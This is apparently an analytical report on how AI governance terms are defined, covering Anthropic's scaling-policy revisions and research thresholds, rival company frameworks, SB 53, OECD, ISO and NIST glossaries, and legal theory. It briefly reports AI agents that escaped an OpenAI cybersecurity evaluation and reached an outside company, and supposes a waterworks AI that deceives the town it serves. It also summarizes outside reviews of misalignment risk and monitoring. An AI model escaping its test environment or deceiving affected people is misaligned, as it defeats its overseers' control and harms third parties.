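The revision took effect on 8 July. In its next risk report, published in August and covering its models as of 15 July, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of less than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the risk report. With the 9-fold baseline from Anthropic's example, that would mean about 76-fold growth, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July.

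Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so its assessments also appeared in filings for investors. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day it disclosed that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second the company's expectations.

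However, the policy attaches some duties to "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that cross the research threshold. If the public version of a risk report covering such a model omits important information, Anthropic must obtain a full external review. If Anthropic has built or will soon build such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It is clear which model is "highly capable" when a particular model can replace researchers, but much less clear when a company meets the threshold by expecting a trend. Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December, so the company had not yet resolved this in the text.

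The expectation clause lets a company act before it has evidence of faster progress. That evidence arrives only after the research that produced it, so a company that waited for proof might strengthen its safeguards too late. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

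OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. OpenAI initially rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each area of risk. In April 2025 it reduced these ratings to two thresholds: "High" for abilities that could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" for abilities that could open new ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels" and defines them separately for each area of risk.

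All three companies have tried to define automated research by its effect on the pace of progress. OpenAI's 2025 framework rated AI self-improvement Critical if, for several months, a generation of model improvement took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. A sustained threefold speed-up could therefore count under Google DeepMind's example but fall short of OpenAI's pace test. A comparison with a fixed period such as 2024 is easier to check than one with Anthropic's estimate of what would have happened without AI, but it cannot separate the effect of AI from that of larger budgets.

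The other two companies have also changed which abilities they track. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main categories in April 2025 and chose to handle it under other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, which overlaps substantially with persuasion.

### Two meanings of "catastrophic risk"

A company that defines its own terms may also have to use a legislator's definition of the same words. California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer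 or user.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", which it explains as the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic mentions SB 53 but leaves that law's requirements to separate documents. Anthropic's definition and the one in SB 53 each cover some harms that the other does not.

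| Possible event | SB 53 | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| A model acting alone carries out a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage | Catastrophic | Probably not |
| A model helps a group make a pathogen that kills millions of people | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Automated research gradually upsets the balance of power between states, without any single incident | Not catastrophic | Catastrophic |

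If Anthropic reports that the catastrophic risk from its models is low, readers therefore cannot infer that the models are unlikely to cause a billion dollars' worth of damage. The difference could matter in court, because SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a statement that is true under the policy's definition could be false under the law's. Readers who see the footnote are less likely to confuse the two definitions.

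A large frontier developer can face civil penalties for not following the framework it publishes under SB 53. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose, so breaking a promise in the RSP does not automatically violate the law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, called the compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on the company's internal use of models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Dario Amodei's reply as defending both the separate framework and the new RSP on the grounds that the company needed flexibility.

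### Learning or retreat

The changelog contains real corrections. "Doubling the rate of progress" was ambiguous before version 3.1, and if a model passes every biology test, the tests are too easy to establish whether anybody can make a weapon with it. Anthropic also publishes its old versions alongside the new ones, so its changes are easier to criticize than those of a company that quietly replaces a document. Some revisions have added constraints. Since version 3.2, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review and must approve the reviewers.

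There is also some evidence that less binding promises can still lead to safety work. The new policy requires a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build a method that finds ways round Anthropic's biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

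Several definitions, however, became less demanding shortly before they were due to apply. In the eight weeks before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level and narrowed the security standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Under version 3.4, meeting the automated research threshold calls for better security, monitoring and reporting, but requires a delay only in certain circumstances that depend on competitors. Calvin's complaint that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop is therefore largely correct.

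The July revision of the research threshold fits this pattern less well. Anthropic made the threshold harder to meet a week before the date its report covered, but announced four months later that it had met the harder version. If Anthropic revised the definition to avoid ever concluding that it had met the threshold, it did not succeed.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. The post accepts that readers could easily have thought otherwise. In Austin's terms, many people heard an unconditional promise, although the text allowed the company to change it. By April 2025, OpenAI's framework had a similar provision, which allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer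 released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. GovAI welcomes the risk reports and published goals but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. This seems the fairest assessment of the rewrite, because the company's unworkable commitments protected nobody, but the new policy rests on arguments that people outside the company need to be able to test.

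A one-word risk rating doesn't show the reasons behind it or how strong the evidence is. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with "low" as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

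The terms of the review limited what it could establish. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, although it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its November work on automated research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors build AI faster.

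Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks outside verification is premature for a more basic reason. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. She wants companies and investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can judge it and the industry can eventually agree on technical standards.

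## Official glossaries: the OECD, ISO/IEC and NIST

Official glossaries change more slowly than Anthropic's vocabulary because many countries or agencies have to agree on them, while Anthropic needs only its board's approval. The bodies that write them also hope that outsiders will adopt the terms. The most widely copied definition is that of "AI system", which determines what a general AI law applies to.

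### "AI system" at the OECD and in the EU

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles on AI in May 2019. In November 2023 its members revised the definition of an AI system in those principles. Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, adopted the next year, closely follows the revised definition.

| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
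|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Machine-based system | Same | Same |
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | As OECD 2023 |
| What it does | Makes outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | As OECD 2023 |
| Examples of outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds content | As OECD 2023 |
| What it can influence | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | As OECD 2023 |
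| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Different systems vary in autonomy | As OECD 2019 |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Not mentioned | Different systems vary in it | A system "may exhibit" it |

The OECD dropped "human-defined" because it suggested that somebody had written the objectives down. ChatGPT acquired some of its objectives by imitating human text and others through RLHF. A self-driving car programmed to obey traffic rules also has an implicit objective, protecting lives, that appears nowhere in its program. The OECD added "content" only to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, since it considers text and images to be technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. It replaced "real" with "physical" because a virtual environment is also real, in that it accepts the system's actions and sends inputs back.

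The OECD was due to give its members a report on the principles within five years, but they updated the definition before that report was finished, partly in the hope of aligning it with rules that the EU and Japan were preparing. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the new wording was expected to go into the AI Act, whose negotiators reached a deal a month later. The OECD and the EU may have influenced each other. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 already had "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments", and either group could have seen the other's drafts.

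The EU AI Act also kept the phrase "operate with varying levels" of autonomy, which the OECD had just removed. The OECD worried that the phrase might seem to describe a single system whose autonomy changes over time, when the OECD meant that systems differ from one another. The Act makes autonomy part of what an AI system is, whereas the OECD mentions it in a separate sentence about how systems differ.

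The hardest word to apply is "infers". In the OECD's explanation, a system infers when it computes an output by processing its input through one or more models and the underlying algorithms. If a tax formula counts as a model, this includes an ordinary payroll program. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out operations automatically under rules people have defined, so the payroll program is probably outside the Act. Two bodies can therefore share a definition almost word for word and still disagree about which systems it covers. The Commission's 2021 proposal instead listed techniques, including machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical estimation. It would have been easier to check a system against that list, but the list would have covered many routine statistics programs.

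### How ISO/IEC 22989 works

ISO and its sister organization for electrical standards, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary for AI, in July 2022. They intended it for companies, governments, non-profit groups and the drafters of other standards (ISO/IEC, 2022).

Each concept in the vocabulary has a numbered entry with a preferred term, any accepted synonyms, a short definition and sometimes notes. A definition that relies on another entry gives that entry's number, so a reader can trace a term back step by step. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a draft amendment on generative AI, provides an example:

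1. A foundation model is an AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks in one or more domains.
2. An AI model is a model used in an AI system.
3. An AI system, in the 2022 standard, is an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives".

The last step contains the phrase that the OECD dropped in 2023, and the draft amendment does not replace it. The first step is broader than California's definition of a foundation model, which requires a broad training data set and generality of output. The draft mentions large amounts of data only in a note about how developers typically build such models. A model trained only on protein sequences could therefore be a foundation model under the ISO draft if biologists could adapt it to many tasks, but it might not be one under California's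 definition.

SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC whose members are national standards bodies, maintains the standard. When the committee reaches consensus on a draft, the national bodies vote on it. At least 75% of those voting must approve the draft, and they then vote on a final draft under the same rule (ISO, 2026).

The generative AI amendment shows how long this takes. ISO/IEC registered the project in October 2023, and national bodies voted on the draft between August and November 2025. A European standards catalogue still lists it as unpublished, with a publication date of March 2027. California proposed, vetoed, redrafted and enacted a law on frontier models in less time. The German standards body's catalogue entry, DIN's *Information technology*, shows that work on a second amendment began in October 2025, before voting on the first had closed. Until ISO publishes the first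 amendment, its wording could change and nobody may cite it as an international standard.

### Two entries under test

The draft has mixed results under the rule that a definition should be able to replace its term. It defines "generative AI" as research and development of the mechanisms, methodologies and applications of generative AI systems, and a "generative AI system" as an AI system based on techniques and models that aim to generate new content. Substituting the second definition into the first produces a long but intelligible phrase. Neither definition is circular, because "generative AI system" is defined in terms of "AI system", not "generative AI".

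The draft defines "generative AI" only as a discipline, while most people use the term for the systems as well. Under that definition, "Generative AI wrote this summary" means that research and development wrote it. The committee could add a second entry for the systems, as it did for "transformer", which has one entry for networks that use a certain mechanism and another for a narrower design that contains such networks.

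The draft handles "AI alignment" less well, describing it as the effort to ensure that the use and outcomes of AI systems are "aligned with the values and expectations of humans and human-centric objectives". This is circular because it explains "alignment" with "aligned". It may not strictly be a definition, since ISO put it in an explanatory clause rather than a numbered entry, but the draft offers no other.

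The description also falls on one side of the dispute between Wei Dai and Paul Christiano. Because it includes outcomes, it is closer to Yudkowsky's broad meaning than to Christiano's. It doesn't specify which humans' values count, so it doesn't determine whether the waterworks system that obeys its director and deceives the town is aligned. The draft then defines "safety alignment" as a subset of alignment that consists of implementing safeguards, whereas safety was the broader term in Christiano's 2016 scheme.

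### NIST's several meanings

NIST took a different approach in its glossary, *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023). It is meant to show people from different fields how others use the same word, not "to declare one specific meaning" for each term. Each entry has room for up to five sourced definitions, as well as a legal definition, synonyms, related terms and notes.

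The compilers began in early 2022 and had about 500 terms by that autumn. They searched standards and government reports first, then scholarly papers and textbooks, and turned to other websites if they found nothing better. When they could not find a definition, they sometimes used one for a similar term. The published glossary had 511 terms, of which 218 (about 43%) had at least two definitions. On its *Glossary* page, NIST still describes it as a beta release in spreadsheet form.

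These are lexical definitions, in the terms of the ISO draft on terminology work. They help a researcher understand why a statistician and a lawyer disagree about "bias", but they are less useful to an auditor, who needs to know which definition applies when deciding whether a particular system is biased.

In practice, other organizations make that choice. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *AI Glossary* takes its definitions from NIST's glossary unless it notes otherwise. HITRUST, a company that certifies information security, does something similar in its *Glossary additions*, though it made some definitions more general and marks the ones it changed. As a result, a state employee or a certified company may see only one of the several definitions that NIST recorded.

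### A list for two legal systems

The EU and the United States tried to agree on single definitions through their Trade and Technology Council. Its experts compared a European and an American definition of each term, then chose one or combined them. The first edition of the council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2023, has 65 terms.

The experts left out 41 other terms, which they listed as "pending" because legislators or other official bodies were still working on them. These included "artificial general intelligence", "foundation models" and "artificial intelligence" itself. "Risk" and "harm" were also pending, although the experts had chosen terms partly because they were essential to a risk-based approach to AI. "Validation" appears among both the defined and the pending terms.

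For the second edition in April 2024, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council asked for comments and received 34 contributions. It amended 24 entries and added 13, including "AI system", whose definition it copied word for word from the OECD. The experts discarded comments about pending terms, so a proposal to define AGI could not have succeeded. They took the lack of comments on 24 of the original terms as evidence of an emerging consensus. That inference is weak, because people may have lacked interest in those entries or time to read them.

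### Four terms in three vocabularies

The table compares how the OECD's principles, both editions of the EU–US list, and ISO/IEC 22989 with its draft amendment treat four of the most disputed terms.

| | OECD | EU–US list | ISO/IEC 22989 and draft amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Not defined | Not defined; "human values for AI" comes closest | Described in a circular sentence, without a numbered entry |
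| Safety | Not defined | Not endangering life, health, property or the environment | "Safety alignment" described as a part of alignment |
| AGI | Not defined | Pending in 2023, not added in 2024 | A system that handles a broad range of tasks with satisfactory performance |
| Frontier | Not defined | Not defined; "foundation models" pending | Not defined; "foundation model" has an entry |

ISO's 2022 definition of AGI is much easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's charter. A chatbot that wrote emails, translated menus and explained recipes acceptably well could qualify. According to a note in the entry, people often use the term in a stronger sense, to mean systems that can perform every task a human can. A dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI would have ended quickly under the main definition, but neither side was using it.

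Researchers who need a definition of "frontier" have had to look outside these glossaries. For example, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of how AI developers argue that their systems are safe, uses the definition of frontier AI that the British government adopted for the Bletchley summit.

### Three ways to define "safety"

Engineers defined safety long before AI companies needed a definition. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises people who write standards, defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A chainsaw can therefore be safe in this sense even though it can injure people. It could become unsafe without any change to the machine if society became less willing to accept such injuries.

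The guide discourages drafters from using "safety" as an adjective, because readers may take it as a guarantee that no risk remains. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

For the EU–US list, the experts chose between two other definitions. The European column quoted Amodei and colleagues on accidents, and the American column quoted an ISO/IEC technical specification. They took the American text: AI systems should not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. This definition applies whether or not anyone intended the harm, but it leaves out discrimination, which has its own entry. It also fails the substitution test, because it is a whole sentence stating a requirement and cannot replace the noun "safety".

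The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. This definition covers deliberate misuse, which the agenda of Amodei and colleagues had excluded.

The definition covers how likely harm is but not how severe. Suppose a translation app will almost certainly cost some customers a few dollars through small errors, while another system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an epidemic that kills a million people, an average of 100 deaths a year. Read literally, the report's definition makes the second system safe, because it is unlikely to cause harm, and the first one unsafe. Guide 51 would almost certainly lead to the opposite judgement. This result is surely unintended, because the report's entry for "risk" includes severity, and its entry for "safety case"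 refers to a system that is "acceptably safe", which brings back the idea of tolerable risk.

The same glossary defines two other disputed terms more carefully. It defines "misalignment" as a tendency to act in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of the developers, the users, a community or society, depending on the context. By this definition, the obedient waterworks system is misaligned with the town but not with its director. The glossary uses "systemic risks" in a sense close to the financial one, concerning how AI changes organizations and society, and notes that the EU's AI Act uses the term differently.

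### Use in laws and research

The OECD's definition has had the clearest effect on legislation. Like the AI Act, Colorado's 2024 AI law defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, for any explicit or implicit objective. California's SB 53 has a similar definition that begins with "an engineered or machine-based system". NIST's AI Risk Management Framework used the same opening in January 2023 and credited its definition to both the OECD and ISO/IEC 22989. "Engineered" is ISO's word and "machine-based" is the OECD's, so California's definition is probably a mixture of the two.

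The OECD (2024) says its definition is meant to establish what counts as an AI system for its own recommendation, which is not binding. The AI Act uses nearly the same wording to help determine who can be fined.

ISO/IEC 22989 has mostly influenced other vocabularies. The EU–US list took its entries for "model training" and "supervised learning" from a draft of the standard. Researchers have borrowed from the OECD. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, adopted five of its 2019 definitions, including "AI system" and "stakeholders". They wanted terms that describe AI as part of an organization and its surroundings, because they found that technical definitions left this context out. For "alignment" and "AGI", researchers continue to cite one another's papers rather than official glossaries.

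### Settling disputes by committee

Standardizing a term early can end a debate that should have continued. The EU–US list defines standards as the outcome of negotiation and says they are hard to change once institutions have adopted them. National standards bodies may be good at negotiating wording, but their votes cannot show whether Dai or Christiano had the better concept of alignment.

Dobbe and colleagues argue that much of the vagueness about whether an AI system is safe comes from disagreement about what it should do and for whom, which mathematical precision cannot resolve. In their view, the people affected have to deliberate about it in the setting where the system will operate, and they need a way to object when the answer is wrong. In 2021 Dobbe and colleagues found it unclear how the EU's planned technical standards could reconcile the needs of different users. Their argument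 counts against a committee trying to fix one tolerable level of risk for everybody, but it does not rule out a general definition such as Guide 51's, which leaves that level to each context.

Supporters of shared terms reply that governments cannot wait. The OECD points out that legislators need a definition to build on, and that laws work together more easily if countries use the same one. The Trade and Technology Council expected common terms to improve legal certainty and reduce compliance costs. For example, if France and Colorado define AI the same way, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants in both places needs to do most of the legal work of classifying it only once. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are also generally expected to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where they exist, so even a voluntary ISO vocabulary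 can affect trade.

This reply is convincing for terms that set the scope of a law, since a regulator can't enforce the AI Act without deciding what counts as an AI system. It is much less convincing for "alignment", because none of the duties in the AI Act or SB 53 described so far depends on that word. SC 42 could delete its sentence on alignment, or list the competing meanings with their sources as NIST does, without making it harder to sell software abroad.

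## Comparing the ways of defining a term

The people in these cases could settle what a term covers in seven ways: leave it with its plain meaning, write a verbal criterion, choose a number as a proxy, let an authority designate cases, ask an expert panel, schedule reviews of the definition, or remove the term. Many rules combine several of these. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a verbal criterion for high-impact capabilities, gives a number above which a model is presumed to meet it, and lets the Commission designate models.

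An authority can also decide without publishing any criteria. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria".

The table scores each strategy on five tests and gives a reason from one case for each score. The last column shows whether the decision-maker has a stake in the answer.

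| Strategy | Covers what it should | Clear in advance | Hard to game | Quick to revise | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain meaning | Fair: Anthropic's "catastrophic risk" includes human extinction, but probably not a $2 billion cyberattack | Poor: importers needed the Supreme Court to tell them that tomatoes were vegetables | Poor: Jensen Huang could announce AGI without giving a criterion | Fair: "alignment" changed without a vote, but nobody could steer it | Good: in the tomato case, a court |
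| Verbal criterion | Good: Anderljung's definition still covers a dangerous model after better ones appear | Poor: nobody could show whether GPT-6 Astra met the charter's test | Poor: Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before announcing that it was in effect | Good: Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023 | Poor: under the 2019 contract, OpenAI's board, although OpenAI stood to gain |
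| Numerical proxy | Poor: most Claude models of 2026 fall below California's threshold | Good: a developer can estimate training compute beforehand | Fair: California counts fine-tuning but does not mention distillation | Poor: California's legislature has to pass a new number | Fair: legislators choose the number, but developers do the counting |
| Designation | Good: the Commission can pick out a strong model below 10^25 operations | Poor: American developers face unspecified criteria | Fair: using less compute is no escape, but a provider can keep quiet | Good: the Commission can decide on one model at a time | Fair: the Commission also enforces the Act |
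| Expert panel | Unknown: Microsoft and OpenAI published no criteria | Poor: the panel would rule only after OpenAI declared AGI | Fair: OpenAI needed the panel's agreement but chose when to ask | Fair: both companies had to agree to any change | Fair: independent experts, but the companies did not say how they would choose them |
| Scheduled review | Fair: Kaplan's figures appeared just before California's first report was due | Good: the old number applies until legislators replace it | Fair: reviewers depend partly on figures that developers keep private | Fair: the review is annual but only advisory | Good: officials advise and elected legislators decide |
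| Removal | Poor: Microsoft's licence now includes the AGI it originally excluded | Good: OpenAI's payments run through 2030 | Good: declaring AGI cannot change the date | Fair: both companies had to agree | Good: nobody, once both had signed |

No strategy scores well on both coverage and advance notice, though the scores depend on the case, and a numerical threshold can do better elsewhere. The drink-driving limit works fairly well because a given blood alcohol level impairs drivers about as much as it did 20 years ago. Training compute has no such stable relationship with a model's abilities. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could once roughly predict those abilities from the resources that went into pretraining, and warns that rules based on this relationship will work less well as companies turn to other methods. In some cases, the mismatch between compute and ability is already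 large. Anthropic's statement, which backslashN quotes, says that in many cases its models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations.

### Vehicles in the park

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why drafters can't anticipate every case. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), discusses a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether roller skates or a child's electric toy car count. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of general words "open texture". In a lecture published in 1958 and quoted on Harvard's *Legal theory* page, he described a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases".

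Hart thought more precise language would not remove the problem, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not fully decided what they want. When they ban cars, they choose quiet over drivers' convenience, but they have not yet chosen between quiet and a child's pleasure in a toy car. Whoever rules on the toy car has to make that choice.

Legislators can reduce the need for later choices by treating a few features of the plain case as decisive. In Hart's view, this achieves certainty by "blindly prejudging" cases that nobody has seen. Still, he thought a fixed rule works well when one feature nearly always outweighs the others, as with killing, where the exceptions are few and easy to describe.

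The American legal theorist Lon Fuller replied that even a plain case can be doubtful. Schauer (2008) recounts Fuller's example, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary language, but keeping it out would do little to protect the park's peace and quiet.

Both arguments apply to the agents that escaped from OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation. The AI Act excludes testing before release, and OpenAI was plainly testing. As with Fuller's truck, the doubt comes from the purpose of the rule rather than from any uncertainty about what "testing" means. Hart's point about aims also fits. The drafters wanted to leave researchers free to experiment, and they had probably not weighed that freedom against the security of an outside company such as Hugging Face. A more precise definition of "testing" would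 not help until somebody decides how to weigh the two.

Hart also described a remedy in which the legislature sets a general standard, such as a "safe system" of work, and a specialist body specifies what it requires in each industry. The EU did something similar when it let the Commission change the compute threshold. This would be harder in the United States because of two recent legal changes discussed in the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and they expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. An agency that updated a vague definition of "frontier model" could therefore lose in court.

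### When a rule is worth writing

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of deciding what the law requires before people act with the costs of deciding it afterwards. A rule sets this in advance, like a speed limit of 90 kilometres per hour. A legal standard leaves much of it to be decided afterwards, for instance when a court judges whether somebody drove at a reasonable speed. Rules usually cost more to create because somebody has to work out the details in advance, while standards usually cost more to use because drivers and courts have to work them out in each case. People are also more likely to comply with a rule if they can cheaply find out what it requires.

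A rule is therefore a better investment when many similar cases will arise. If W is the extra cost of writing the rule and A is the extra cost of applying the standard to one case, the rule is cheaper when the number of cases is greater than

W / A

Suppose that choosing and defending the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations cost €1.8 million more than writing a vague standard, and that each assessment under the standard would cost the provider and the Commission an extra €90,000 between them. The threshold would then break even after 20 models. If 12 models a year need a decision and the threshold stays useful for three years, it is applied to 36 models and saves money overall. If better training methods make it obsolete after one year, it is applied to only 12, and the standard would have been cheaper.

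These figures are invented, but they show that a rule's lifespan matters as much as the number of cases each year. They leave out the harm from wrong answers, which could be much greater than the cost of legal work if a dangerous model isn't scrutinized.

Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how complex it is, so a rule can be detailed and a standard can be simple. California could therefore add a spending test to make its definition more accurate. The definition would be more complex, but it would still be a rule because companies could apply it in advance.

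### Teams that play for the same title

Hart and Kaplow are most useful when people broadly agree on what a rule is for. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) deals with terms where they do not. It describes an imaginary sport with no points, referees or end to the season. Each team specializes in one quality of bowling, such as speed or direction. The champions are whichever team plays best, and each team's supporters call their own side "the champions". They cannot settle the matter because they disagree about what playing best means. Gallie thought that "art", "democracy" and "a Christian life" work in much the same way.

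He gave seven conditions for such a concept. "Alignment" meets most of them.

| Gallie's condition | Does "alignment" meet it? |
|---|---|
| People use the term to credit a valued achievement | Yes, calling a model "aligned" is praise |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, including motives, competence and results |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes, Christiano emphasized motives and Yudkowsky results |
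| The achievement can change in ways nobody can predict | Yes, researchers later applied the word to chatbots |
| Each side knows that others contest its use and understands their criteria | Yes, as Dai and Christiano's exchanges show |
| All sides recognize the authority of an original example | Doubtful, because nobody had aligned a smarter-than-human system |
| Competition between the uses helps to develop the achievement | Unclear, because it clarified some ideas but also caused confusion |

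Gallie added the last two conditions to distinguish contested concepts from confused ones, where people use one term for two things and could stop arguing if they separated the two meanings. The supporters in Gallie's example would not accept separate trophies for speed and direction, because each group believes its team plays the whole game best. Much of the dispute over "alignment" seems to have been confusion. Dai was willing to give the broad and narrow concepts separate names if everybody adopted them.

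ISO could usefully write separate entries for intent alignment and outcome alignment, but neither the new names nor a vote of its members would settle whose values a system should serve, or which of a person's conflicting wishes should count. That part of the dispute looks more like a contest in Gallie's sense.

Gallie thought that endless disputes can be rational. An argument can justify a change of mind in somebody who was already wavering, and it can have force even for people it does not convert. Christiano, for example, accepted Dai's evidence that Yudkowsky's definition came first, but still thought the definition was terrible. Gallie hoped that people who recognized a concept as contested would treat rival uses as a source of criticism and argue better. He recognized that they might instead stop arguing and try to eliminate their opponents, but he did not think this was a good reason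 to hide that the concept was contested.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Because "frontier model" is so hard to define, a law could apply to companies instead. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes this for the largest AI developers. It points out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models can also improve their answers by doing more computation when a user asks a question.

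Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that "training compute" is itself hard to define. A legislator would have to decide whether to count

- the computing that produced artificial training data,
- training runs that failed and had to restart, and
- any learning that continues after release.

How compute is counted can determine whether a law applies. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations training a model, then tries three ways of continuing the training, each using another 2 × 10^25, and keeps only the best. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 if the discarded attempts count, which is above California's threshold of 10^26, but only 8 × 10^25 if they don't. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting discarded attempts because developers could otherwise hide much of their work from oversight.

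Ball and Ramakrishnan share the worry that a capability threshold would discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities. They add that some dangers do not come from any particular model. For example, a spy might steal a powerful training method, or a company might quietly abolish an internal safety check.

Supporters of regulating AI companies rather than individual models compare the companies to banks. Regulators can largely approve a drug by examining the product, because a drug rarely becomes riskier through something the manufacturer does after shipping it. But a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous, so regulators supervise the bank. A law about companies also avoids the question of when a modified model counts as a new one. It could require a developer to report its important discoveries and decisions at regular intervals.

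One sample definition of a "covered frontier developer" is a person or company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must aim at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition".

This definition still requires deciding who counts as a "developer". The phrase about human cognition revives much of the dispute over AGI. Measuring spending also requires accounting rules. If a company buys $1.5 billion worth of chips and uses 60% of their time for research and the rest to serve customers, its spending could count as either $900 million or $1.5 billion, depending on the rule. A company might also divide its research among subsidiaries to avoid being covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that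 courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms.

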